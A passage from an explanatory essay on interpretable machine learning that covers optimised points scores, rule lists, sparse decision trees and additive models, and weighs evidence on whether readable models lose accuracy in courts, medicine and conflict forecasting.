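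The problem of finding the best short model is easy to state but hard to solve. Each feature is either in the model or out of it, so a computer can't reach the best model through small adjustments, and the number of candidates multiplies with every feature. Builders long relied on shortcuts such as rounding, and programs have only recently been able to search for the best short model directly.

| Family | Form of the rule | What limits its size | What the user does |
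| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points score | A sum of small whole numbers | A penalty or cap on features | Adds the points and looks up the risk |
| Rule list | If, else if, else | A penalty on rules | Reads down to the first rule that fits |
| Sparse decision tree | Branching yes/no questions | A penalty on leaves, the end points of the tree | Follows one path |
| Additive model with pair terms | A sum of curves and a few two-feature tables | A limit on the number of pairs | Reads one value off each graph and adds them |

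### Points scores

Doctors use a points score called CHADS2 to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke. A patient with no points has a risk of 1.9%, and one with all six has a risk of 18.2%. A panel of experts set those points. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, developed a method called RiskSLIM that finds the points from data instead. It minimises

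(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i · s_i)) + C₀ × (number of features with points)

Here s_i is the total for case i, including a constant, and y_i is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. The first part, the logistic loss, is low when cases in which the event happened have high totals. The points must be whole numbers within a range such as −5 to 5. The logistic curve converts each total into a risk.

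RiskSLIM replaces the curved loss with flat surfaces that touch it from below, which makes the problem much easier to solve. It adds surfaces as it runs and discards any region that cannot contain a better score. When the lowest possible value equals the value of the best score found, this proves that no better score exists. On an artificial dataset with 50,000 cases and 20 features, RiskSLIM came within 10% of the best value in 9 minutes and found the best score after 234 minutes.

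The proof is useful when the score turns out to be poor, because it rules out a bad search as the cause. Either no points score of this kind fits the data well, or the builders' own requirements exclude those that do. Builders often require, for example, at most three age thresholds, or a limit on how much more often the score flags one group than another.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) explain in *FasterRisk* why the simpler method of fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights works badly. To get a short model, the usual method shrinks all the weights until most reach zero, which also distorts the ones that remain. Rounding distorts them further. In their example, the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the strongest feature counts the same as the next two and the other three drop out.

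FasterRisk avoids this in three steps. It first looks for a small set of features with good unrounded weights, adding one feature at a time and keeping the ten best partial models at each stage. It then collects other sets of features that fit almost as well. Finally, it multiplies each model's weights by various constants before rounding them one by one, and keeps the version with the lowest loss. The multiplier changes only the table that converts points into risks, so users still add small whole numbers. The process takes minutes and guarantees that rounding adds little to the loss, but it doesn't guarantee the best possible score.

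A points score includes an interaction only if the builder thinks to add one. Suppose someone fits a score to Version B with one line for a missed date and one for a pending charge, and all four kinds of defendant are equally common. The best fit gives risks of about 5% with neither mark, 15% with one and 35% with both, where Version B gives 10%, 10% and 40%. The score is wrong for all four kinds of defendant, even though anyone can check its addition. Adding a third feature, "has both marks", would fix it.

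### Rule lists and the CORELS search

A rule list handles combinations more naturally. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, fitted one to records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether people would reoffend within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict yes.
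3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

The order of the rules matters because each rule applies only to people whom the earlier rules did not cover. A reader can see that an 18-year-old man with a clean record gets a "yes" and a woman with the same record gets a "no". Whether a court may use such a rule is a legal question, which readers can raise without an explanation method.

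The CORELS program searches for the rule list that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus λ for each rule. With λ at 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of all predictions. Even 100 candidate conditions allow 970,200 ordered lists of three, so CORELS rules out whole groups of lists at once.

Suppose the best list so far has three rules and is wrong in 30% of cases, so its total is 0.33. The program then considers lists that begin with two rules that already misclassify 32% of all cases. Later rules can't correct these errors because they apply only to cases the first two rules didn't classify. Every list that begins this way therefore has a total of at least 0.34, so the program drops them all. Other shortcuts follow from the formula. With λ at 0.01, for example, the best list can't have more than 50 rules.

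When nothing is left to check, CORELS certifies that its list is optimal. Angelino and colleagues report that on datasets with thousands of cases and hundreds of candidate conditions, CORELS usually found the best list in seconds and certified it within about ten minutes. The certificate applies to the training data, the chosen λ and the conditions the builder supplied. It doesn't guarantee that the list will do well on new defendants, or that no tree or points score would do better.

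The penalty also affects which groups can have their own rule. Angelino and colleagues prove that every rule in an optimal list must catch at least a share λ of the cases. With 10,000 court records and λ at 0.01, that minimum is 100 records, so a group of 80 people cannot have its own rule, however different its risk is. Its members fall under a broader rule or the default.

Counting errors causes another problem for courts. In the prosecutor's data that Jung and colleagues used, about 13% of defendants missed a court date, so a list that always predicts "no" is wrong only 13% of the time. A "yes" rule can reduce the errors only if more than half of the people it catches missed court. In Version B, no group has a risk above 40%, so CORELS would return an empty list that predicts "no" for everyone. A court that wants graded advice needs a probability on each line:

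If the defendant has missed a date before and has a pending charge, the risk is 0.40. Otherwise it is 0.10.

This is all of Version B, and the word "and" shows the interaction. Some rule lists give probabilities, such as the falling rule lists that Angelino and colleagues mention, in which the risk decreases from one line to the next. The CORELS search doesn't directly apply to them.

### Sparse decision trees

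A program usually grows a decision tree greedily. It picks the question that best separates the cases, splits them, and repeats this in each branch without revisiting earlier splits. This is fast, but it can miss patterns that appear only after two questions. Suppose the risk is 0.40 for defendants with exactly one of two marks, a missed date or a pending charge, and 0.10 for everyone else, with all four combinations equally common. Splitting on either mark alone leaves both groups with an average risk of 0.25. Neither question therefore has any benefit by the greedy criterion, although together they reveal the entire pattern.

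Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, search over whole trees instead. Their program, GOSDT, minimises

loss + λ × (number of leaves)

GOSDT uses the same kind of bounds as CORELS. Different questions can lead to the same group of people, and the best way to split that group further doesn't depend on how it arose, so the program saves work by solving each such problem only once. GOSDT can also minimise losses other than the plain error rate, for example by giving a missed "yes" more weight than a false one, or optimise the AUC, which avoids the empty list that CORELS would return for Version B.

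Optimal trees can be considerably smaller than greedy ones. For Monk 2, a classic test problem, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows a greedy tree with 16 leaves and a GOSDT tree with 9. According to the same survey, the best methods of the time took up to about ten minutes on data with thousands of cases and tens of yes/no features. Numerical features such as age slow the search because every value in the data is a possible place to split. Lin and colleagues show that a common shortcut, which skips some of these places, can exclude the best tree. In an example they constructed, the shortcut lowered the highest achievable training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

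Recent work gains speed by giving up some of the guarantee that the tree is the best possible. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) uses a boosted model to guess which parts of the search GOSDT can skip. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) observed that greedy choices do most harm near the top of a tree. Their program, SPLIT, therefore tries all combinations of the first few questions, assuming greedy choices below them, and then optimises the lower branches. On bike rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for GOSDT. A simpler variant usually needed about a second. Babbar and colleagues prove that SPLIT never does worse on the training objective than a greedy tree under the same limits, but it can't certify that its tree is the best.

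They measure readability by the number of leaves, and cite two earlier studies in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to understand. One of those studies also found that people rated deep trees as more interpretable than shallow ones with the same number of leaves, so a limit on depth alone is a poor proxy for readability.

### Additive models with pair terms

Points scores, rule lists and trees all cut age into bands, and a linear model assumes that each year has the same effect. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that neither courts nor hospitals have much use for a straight line here, since the risk of reoffending should fall with age and then level off. A generalized additive model can draw that curve. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, use a version with pair terms:

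g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

E[y] is the predicted risk, and g is the scale on which the terms add up, usually the log-odds. Each f_j is a curve for one feature, and each f_ij is a table for a pair. The fitting program first builds the best model it can without pairs, as a sum of many small trees that each use one feature. It then ranks all possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain and adds the top few, using tests on held-out data to decide how many. Slides by Caruana (2022), *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, call these models explainable boosting machines (EBMs).

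Version B shows how the fitting works. For simplicity, let the terms add up on the probability scale. Without pairs, the best fit is the line that LIME found with equal weights, which is 0.075 too low for defendants with both marks or neither and 0.075 too high for those with one. That leftover pattern becomes the pair term:

| Term | Value for this defendant |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.175 |
| Missed a date before | +0.075 if yes, −0.075 if no |
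| Pending charge | +0.075 if yes, −0.075 if no |
| The two together | +0.075 if both or neither, −0.075 if only one |

*n*-Shapley Values recovered these same terms from Version B, but here the terms are the model itself, so users see the interaction on its own line without running an explanation method. A hasty reader can still misread the separate lines for the two marks, so the builder may prefer to print the model as 0.10 + 0.30·x1·x2.

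On the log-odds scale, adding 1 to the total multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Caruana and colleagues centre every term so that it averages zero over the training cases. A positive term therefore raises the total relative to its average over those cases, as in SHAP.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

Caruana and colleagues' main case comes from a large research project in the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but one team also tried a system that learned readable rules. One of these rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

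Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than patients without asthma. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A model that predicts deaths under existing care therefore correctly assigns a lower risk to patients with asthma. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would withhold the care that had kept these patients alive.

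The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix this, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without the patients who had it. But they could not find out what similar patterns the networks had learned, perhaps about pregnant women, who might also have received extra care, so they chose logistic regression instead. It also gave asthma a negative weight, but they could see that weight and change it.

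Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to data on 14,199 patients from the same project. The model had 56 terms, one for each of 46 features and 10 for pairs of features. The asthma term was again negative, as were the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, adds heart disease to the list and explains that nobody noticed these patterns in the 1990s because the rule-based system had not learned them.

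The developers can delete a suspicious term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting a term doesn't shift the overall level of risk, because every term averages zero. Redrawing is harder to justify in detail because it replaces data with medical judgement, and the records contain few untreated asthma patients from whom to estimate how high the curve should go. The repaired model would also probably look less accurate on test patients from the same hospitals, because the old pattern holds for them too.

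A SHAP plot of the neural network might well have shown the asthma pattern, so this case doesn't prove that only readable models can reveal such problems. The additive model's advantage is that its graphs describe it completely, so reviewers who check all 56 terms have checked the whole model. They can also change one term without altering the others.

A court could run into the same problem. Suppose its staff phone every defendant who has missed a court date before, and the calls work so well that these defendants turn up more often than others. A model fitted to the records would give defendants a lower risk of missing court if they had missed a date before. If the court then used the score to decide whom to call, it would stop calling the people who most needed the calls. Whether the asthma term needs repair also depends on how the model is used. In his 2022 slides, Caruana describes the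 original pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before being used to decide on treatment.

### Letting users choose among models

Several short models often fit the same data about equally well, and newer programs return all or many of them. FasterRisk, for example, produced two scores for predicting whether a breast lesion is malignant, with test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859. The scores share four of their five lines and differ only in the fifth, which subtracts two points for an oval shape in the first score and adds one point for an age of 45 or more in the second. Liu and colleagues suggest that doctors pick whichever score fits better with what they know.

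For trees and rule lists, researchers try to list every model whose total is close to the best one, called the Rashomon set. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to do this. Listing the trees can take hours. Babbar and colleagues' program RESPLIT estimates the list faster. An analysis of the bike-rental data that required ten such lists took 194 seconds with RESPLIT, down from 14,330. For data on people whom COMPAS had scored, all 27 trees it returned belonged in the set. For a dataset of spam emails, only 850 of the 1,422 trees it returned belonged, though most of the others came close.

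*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents an "anytime" method, which users can stop early while keeping the trees it has found so far. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) presents a method that evaluates each possible first question by completing the tree greedily, repeats this further down the tree, and returns a set of good trees.

Being able to choose among decision trees gives a court influence over its tool. Judges and defence lawyers could reject a tree that uses a feature they consider unfair, often with little loss of accuracy. But two trees with the same error rate can be wrong about different people, so whoever picks one also decides which defendants it flags. The data can't determine which tree to pick, so the court should record who chose it and why.

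### What readability does not guarantee

A model from any of these families can become too large to understand, as Lipton warned. Rudin considers a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. A balanced tree with 4,096 leaves fails this test, even though each defendant's path has only 12 questions. Defendants can check every answer on their own path, but the whole tree is too large for anyone to see what it predicts for everyone else.

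Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has 4,456 terms. To explain a prediction, they show the six terms that raised the patient's risk most. These values are exact parts of the formula, unlike LIME's coefficients. But as with LIME, the user sees only a short list of contributions, and has to trust the computer for the total. Caruana and colleagues say that people can fully understand such predictions, which seems too generous by Lipton's standard that a person should be able to step through every calculation.

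Correlated features make single terms hard to interpret. One patient in that study had been admitted 40 times in total, 19 times in the past year, 10 times in the past six months and 4 times in the past three. Each count has its own term, and the four terms added 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 to the log-odds. A recent admission appears in all four counts, so no single term gives the effect of an admission. Together the terms multiply the odds of readmission by about three, which is the safer figure to report. A different fit could divide the same total differently among the four terms and predict almost the same risks.

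Seeing the weight a model gives a factor does not show that the factor causes the outcome. Angelino and colleagues write that CORELS models "cannot be used for policy-making because they are not causal models". The readmission model predicts a lower risk for patients with very many recent outpatient visits. Many of them are dialysis patients who see a doctor every week, so sending other patients to the clinic as often would not necessarily keep them out of hospital.

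A short formula can depend on inputs that are themselves hard to understand. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as zero, which meant "normal" or "not measured". The model's graph for heart rate makes no sense without knowing that. The model also gave a lower risk to patients who had no result for a certain blood test, probably because doctors don't order it for people who look healthy, so the input reflects the doctor's impression as well as the patient's blood.

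A court's points score might include a line such as "rated high-risk by a commercial questionnaire: 3 points". The defendant can check that the three points are in the total, but the company that sells the questionnaire does not disclose the reasons for the rating.

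## Whether readable models predict less accurately

A court that insists on a points score or a short rule list gives up some accuracy if bigger models predict better. Researchers have mostly found no measurable loss of accuracy on records of reoffending, but a 2026 study found a small loss on a wider set of public datasets. The comparisons on armed conflict are too weak to settle the question.

### Rudin's claim and who should prove the gain

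Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her claim covers tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or the number of earlier arrests. On such data, she writes, boosted trees, random forests and neural networks often do no better than logistic regression or a rule list, provided the features are well prepared. She excludes images and speech, where the data are raw pixels or sound and the choice of algorithm matters much more. She also allows that some field might need an opaque model, though she has not found such a field in her own work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and lending.

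Rudin argues, in part, that there was never much evidence for a trade-off. A chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain, but its axes have no units and no experiment produced the curve. She adds that reviewers often reject papers that report small gains, so researchers have a reason to tune their own method carefully and its competitors badly. People who promote readable methods have the same incentive, and much of the evidence for those methods comes from Rudin's own group.

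One of Rudin's examples is a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. Entrants were supposed to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed as well as the opaque ones, and an additive model she worked on won a prize.

Another example comes from her work on New York's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1%. Her team gained far more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data. She concludes that comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset understates the benefits of readable models. That seems right, but a team could also use a readable model to find the errors and then train an opaque one on the corrected data. The example therefore supports building a readable model more strongly than it supports deploying one.

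Rudin suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter would forbid an opaque model wherever a readable one performs equally well. The milder would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

### Why noisy outcomes favour short models

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman named the "Rashomon effect" in 2001. Rudin argues that if the set of these near-best models, called the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read.

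In her 2025 essay on Breiman, Rudin explains why noise should make the set larger. An outcome is noisy if two people with identical records can end up differently, as defendants do. The argument runs in steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample of cases to the next, so models that fit the old cases well do worse on new ones.
2. The builder sees the poor test results and switches to a simpler class of models, for example trees with fewer branches.
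3. Within that class, a larger fraction of the models look about equally good.
4. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones closely, so some of these good models have even simpler neighbours that predict almost as well.

Version B of the invented court score shows that a wrong formula can predict almost as accurately as the right one. If missed court dates follow Version B, the best points score without a combined line is wrong about every defendant's risk by about five percentage points. We can measure each formula's error by coding a missed date as 1 and an appearance as 0, then averaging the squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome. Version B has an error of 0.1275 and the points score 0.1300, only 2% higher. Nearly all of the error comes from outcomes that neither formula could predict. In a test on 200 new defendants, the points score would have the lower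 error about one time in six, by chance.

Rudin contrasts this with problems that have little noise. A photograph of a chair contains enough information to identify the chair, so models can keep improving until they are nearly always right. Neural networks dominate such tasks, but she thinks they have achieved little on noisy ones.

Rudin also counts additive models and optimised decision trees as "simple". Breiman believed that accuracy usually required complex models, but Rudin thinks he was comparing them with straight-line models and with decision trees grown by the greedy methods of 1984. One of Breiman's commenters, Bruce Hoadley, had already reported that his credit-scoring models performed the same on test data with anything from 27 to 36 features, and that an additive scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception,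 but Rudin considers it the norm.

The argument is a reason to expect an accurate short model, but it doesn't guarantee one for any particular court. It holds only if the data are noisy enough and the simple class of models closely approximates the complex one. If risk depended on particular combinations of seven features, no model short enough to fit on an index card would predict nearly as well as a complex one. Someone still has to fit both kinds of model to the same cases and compare them.

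### Comparisons on reoffending

In the best-known comparison, *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a linear model with two features, age and number of earlier convictions, was nearly equivalent to the commercial score COMPAS, which they described as having 137 features. They also asked 400 people recruited online to each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predict who would reoffend within two years. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, which summarises the experiment, these people were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%.

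The company that sells COMPAS, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items measure a person's needs and play no part in the risk score, and that the researchers had no independent sample for validation. The first point weakens the contrast between 2 inputs and 137 but doesn't change the near-tie in accuracy. The second is a fair warning that the result might not hold for other defendants.

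The three-rule CORELS list for Broward County supports the same conclusion. Rudin reports that, on the Broward data, its rates of correct and mistaken predictions, both of arrest and of no arrest, are similar to those of COMPAS.

These results are weaker evidence about complexity than people often assume, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, on Rudin's reading, it is secret rather than complex. A tie with COMPAS therefore doesn't show that a rule list would match a well-tuned boosted model, but it suggests that a court in Broward County gains no accuracy from the secrecy and the long questionnaire.

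A longer questionnaire may even make predictions less accurate, because each added item can be entered wrongly. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all 130-item questionnaires will contain an error (about 73%, if mistakes are independent). At the same rate, the inputs to a rule list that needs only age, sex and earlier offences would contain an error about 3% of the time. If equivant is right that most items don't affect the risk score, fewer of those errors matter, but comparisons on clean research data still don't measure their effect.

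*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) reports the more relevant test, which compared opaque and readable models trained on the same records. The researchers used data from Broward County and the state of Kentucky, and counted a person as reoffending if a new charge led to a conviction. They predicted six outcomes (any crime, violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanour) over six months and over two years, for a total of twelve problems. The opaque models were not significantly better on any of them. Several readable models matched the opaque ones and predicted better than COMPAS or the PSA. Some readable models fit in a one-page table, while others need a set of graphs.

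"Not significantly better" doesn't rule out a small real advantage. Rudin is also one of the paper's four authors, so the paper isn't independent support for her claim. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review from outside her group, covers studies that predict reoffending and also finds that logistic regression and random forests perform similarly. The average AUC across these studies is 0.74, well short of perfect, as expected for a noisy outcome. But the review compares results from different populations, so it is weaker evidence than testing both models on the same cases.

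Wang and colleagues also found that models trained in one of the two places tended to predict worse in the other. They recommend training a model on local data and updating it as patterns change. A court may therefore get better predictions from a readable model fitted to its own cases than from an opaque one fitted elsewhere.

### Comparisons on armed conflict

Conflict forecasters also disagree about whether readable models predict less accurately. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone and colleagues, 2010) describes a simple model with only a few variables that identified countries heading for instability two years ahead with over 80% accuracy. In 2016 Muchlinski and colleagues reported that a random forest predicted the onset of civil war better than logistic regression.

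Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2019) then challenged how Muchlinski and colleagues had used cross-validation to measure accuracy. In cross-validation, researchers repeatedly fit a model to part of the data and test it on the rest. If they use the same rounds to choose a model's settings and to report its accuracy, the reported accuracy is too high because the chosen settings scored well partly by luck. When Neunhoeffer and Sternberg separated the two uses, they could not reproduce the original findings.

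Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) make a larger claim for their neural network in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*. The network forecasts monthly deaths from conflict in 191 countries and in 13,110 grid cells of about 50 by 50 kilometres. They tested its forecasts on data from August 2024 to July 2025 and compared them with those of several other methods, including VIEWS, an established early-warning system. The table gives the typical error in deaths, calculated so that large errors count most.

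| Months ahead | Countries: DynAttn | Countries: VIEWS | Grid cells: DynAttn | Grid cells: VIEWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 105 | 282 | 4.99 | 10.43 |
| 7 | 404 | 531 | 50.11 | 50.05 |
| 8 | 152 | 298 | 7.25 | 7.24 |
| 12 | 278 | 505 | 10.96 | 14.30 |

At country level, DynAttn has a large advantage over VIEWS at every horizon. Iacus and colleagues write that DynAttn also has the lowest error at every horizon for grid cells, but in their own figures VIEWS is very slightly better at seven and eight months.

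The study is a weak test of readable models because it includes hardly any. The main one, a linear model that selects its own features, produced usable forecasts for only 103 to 112 of the 191 countries, depending on the horizon. Its error at seven months was a 54-digit number of deaths, which means the calculation failed and doesn't show how well a sound linear model would have done. Another model, Prophet, is fairly easy to follow because it adds up a trend and seasonal patterns. Its error twelve months ahead was 305 deaths, not far from DynAttn's 278, but one month ahead it was 239, compared with DynAttn's 105.

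Iacus and colleagues did not test the most obvious short rule, forecasting that next month will resemble the last few. It would be a serious competitor, because they found that in many of the most violent countries the network relies mainly on past deaths. The test period is also limited, since each error in the table comes from a single month and is dominated by a few wars.

DynAttn's developers describe it as interpretable, but it isn't readable by design in the sense used here. The country version has 888,180 adjustable numbers, and the procedure trains a separate copy for every country. Each feature passes through a multiplier that can shrink it to zero, so an analyst can see which features enter the network. To learn what the network does with them, the analyst has to change or remove a feature and run the forecast again, which is a post-hoc explanation. On this evidence, a foreign ministry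 that adopted DynAttn would get more accurate forecasts than it would from VIEWS, but its staff could not work through a forecast by hand.

### A benchmark where the opaque models won

The best recent evidence against Rudin's claim comes from Selbæk and Hammer's *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026). They trained four kinds of opaque model on 13 public datasets: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, which separate cases with curved boundaries. For comparison, they fitted an additive model, which draws one smooth curve per feature. They also built predictors from explanations alone to measure how much of a model each explanation conveys.

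To do this with SHAP, they calculate the shares for a sample of training cases, group the cases by the value of one feature and average that feature's shares within each group. The averages form a curve for that feature. To predict a new case, they read one number off each feature's curve and add these numbers to the average prediction, with no further fitting.

Applied to Version B, the method gives a missed date a share of 0.1125 for defendants with a pending charge and 0.0375 for those without, so its average share is 0.075. The pending charge has the same average share. For a defendant with both marks, the predictor built from the explanation therefore gives 0.175 + 0.075 + 0.075 = 0.325. The model itself gives 0.40, and the two differ because averaging has removed the interaction.

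On the datasets with a yes/no outcome, the average AUCs were:

| Predictor | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Opaque models, average of the four kinds | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the data | 0.900 |
| Predictor built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model fitted to the data | 0.883 |
| Predictor built from LIME | 0.845 |
| Same score for everyone | 0.500 |

The opaque models score 0.017 higher than the additive model. Out of 1,000 random pairs, each with one case where the event happened and one where it did not, the opaque models rank 917 correctly and the additive model ranks 900 correctly.

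Selbæk and Hammer conclude that an accurate opaque model with explanations attached performs well, because its users keep the extra accuracy and lose little of what the additive model would have shown them. The SHAP predictor does retain about 95% of the opaque models' advantage over chance. But it scores below the additive model, so it recovers none of the opaque models' 0.017 lead over that model. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this lead to interactions, which curves for single features cannot express. On their account, then, the explanations leave out what makes the opaque model more accurate. The additive model conveys everything the curves do and needs no separate explanation. They accept that their results don't settle the debate, which also depends on whether people can audit and contest a score.

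The size of the gap is uncertain. It could be smaller, because Selbæk and Hammer's additive model had no pair terms, which Caruana and colleagues' readable models can include. It could also be larger, because 0.917 is an average over four kinds of opaque model, and the best kind for each dataset probably did better. Selbæk and Hammer also did not test tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many different tables. Their narrow error ranges describe only how results vary when the same datasets are split differently, so they don't indicate what gap to expect on a new dataset.

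The datasets matter too, because they include spam emails, speech sounds and wine quality, but no court records. Rudin's theory predicts a larger advantage for complex models where outcomes are less noisy, and whether an email is spam depends much less on chance than whether a defendant will turn up. The average in the table can't show whether the gap comes mainly from the less noisy datasets, but it does show that nobody should assume a readable model is equally accurate without checking. Checking would take a court little extra work, since it needs the same records to fit either model.

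### Equally accurate models can score the same person differently

Two equally accurate models can be wrong about different people, and their error rate limits how many people can get different predictions from them. If each model is wrong in 35% of cases, roughly COMPAS's error rate in Dressel and Farid's comparison, their predictions could in principle differ for as many as 70% of defendants. If each is wrong in 5% of cases, their predictions can differ for at most 10%. Noise makes an accurate short model more likely to exist, but it also allows equally accurate models to give different predictions for more people.

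A small example shows what happens to the explanations. Suppose the true risk of missing court is 10% with neither mark, 25% with one and 40% with both, and all four kinds of defendant are equally common. A builder who may use only one feature has two equally good choices:

| Defendant | True risk | Score from the missed date alone | Score from the pending charge alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
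| neither | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| missed date only | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.175 |
| pending charge only | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| both | 0.40 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

Each score has a squared error only about 3% above that of the true risks, yet the two disagree on half of all defendants. Someone who missed a court date but has no pending charge gets 0.325 from the first and 0.175 from the second. SHAP would attribute +0.075 to the missed date in the first score and −0.075 to the absence of a pending charge in the second. Both explanations are faithful, and both models are short enough to print on the defendant's form. But a reader couldn't learn from either explanation that an equally good model would have put this person on the other side of the average.

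Such alternatives are easy to generate. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* describes an experiment on 7,214 records of people whom COMPAS had scored. Using just six yes/no features, the researchers generated 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions. They wanted to know how important race was for predicting reoffending, and a single model could have misled them.

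Rudin considers this variety an advantage, because experts can add their own requirements without losing accuracy. She acknowledges that other researchers disagree. Her view is convincing for the people who choose the model, but less reassuring for a defendant whose score depends on their choice.

Explaining one model, whether with SHAP or by reading its rule, is not enough to show how important a feature is in the data. In her 2025 essay, Rudin recommends a method her group developed for this purpose, the Rashomon Importance Distribution. It draws many new samples from the data, finds many good models for each sample and reports the full range of the feature's importance across those models.

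Similarly, a court in the example above could tell the judge that equally accurate models put this defendant's risk anywhere between 0.175 and 0.325. A defence lawyer would learn more from that range than from a faithful account of either model alone, because it shows how much the score depends on which model the builder chose.

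## Experiments on how people use explanations

People predict a model's output more accurately when they can see the short formula that produces it. In a series of experiments on apartment prices, however, seeing the formula did not make people follow the model more closely, and in three of the four experiments it made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Explanations can also raise people's trust in AI-assisted rulings, which is an improvement only if the rulings are sound.

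### Four outcomes

Studies of explanations measure at least four things, and an explanation can improve one without improving the rest:

- Simulation: can the person predict what the model will say about a new case?
- Error detection: does the person notice when the model is badly wrong, and correct for it?
- Decision quality: are the person's final decisions more accurate than they would be without the explanation?
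- Trust: does the person report more confidence in the model, or follow its advice more often?

An explanation can make people trust a model more while making their decisions worse, so an experiment that measures only trust can mistake a harmful explanation for a helpful one. Suppose a court's tool gives yes/no advice that is right in 80 cases out of 100. The judge follows it in 72 of those 80 cases and in 8 of the 20 where it is wrong, so 84 decisions are right. The court then adds an explanation to every piece of advice, and the judge follows the tool in 76 of the 80 cases and in 18 of the 20. The judge now follows the tool 94 times instead of 80, but only 78 decisions are right.

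Good reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An experiment can measure good reliance only if it includes cases in which the advice is wrong.

### A visible formula for apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. The researchers randomly varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether the screen showed or hid the model's weights. Everyone saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each one and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the screen presented the model.

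In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group worked without a model. The two-feature formula was simple enough to calculate in one's head, since it added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant.

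People who could see this short formula were the best at simulation. Their advantage over the other groups with a model was large, at about 0.9 standard deviations (converted from the reported test statistic). But their own price estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people who had a hidden eight-feature model. The experiment had enough participants to detect a difference of $50,000 about four times out of five, so it would probably have detected a large effect.

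On ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one, but less accurate than the model itself. They would have done better if they had adjusted its predictions less.

To test whether people notice a model's mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone, which is plainly too much. People who could see the weights gave estimates closer to the formula's inflated price than people who could not. The difference was small, about 0.2 standard deviations. It was about 0.3 in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

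This is surprising because anyone who reads the formula can see its flaw, which is that it raises the predicted price for extra bathrooms however few bedrooms there are. The researchers used the formula in this way to design the apartment. The readable model therefore helped people who looked for its weaknesses but not those who used it case by case. In a court, a points score might likewise help the staff who audit it but not the judge who reads it during a hearing.

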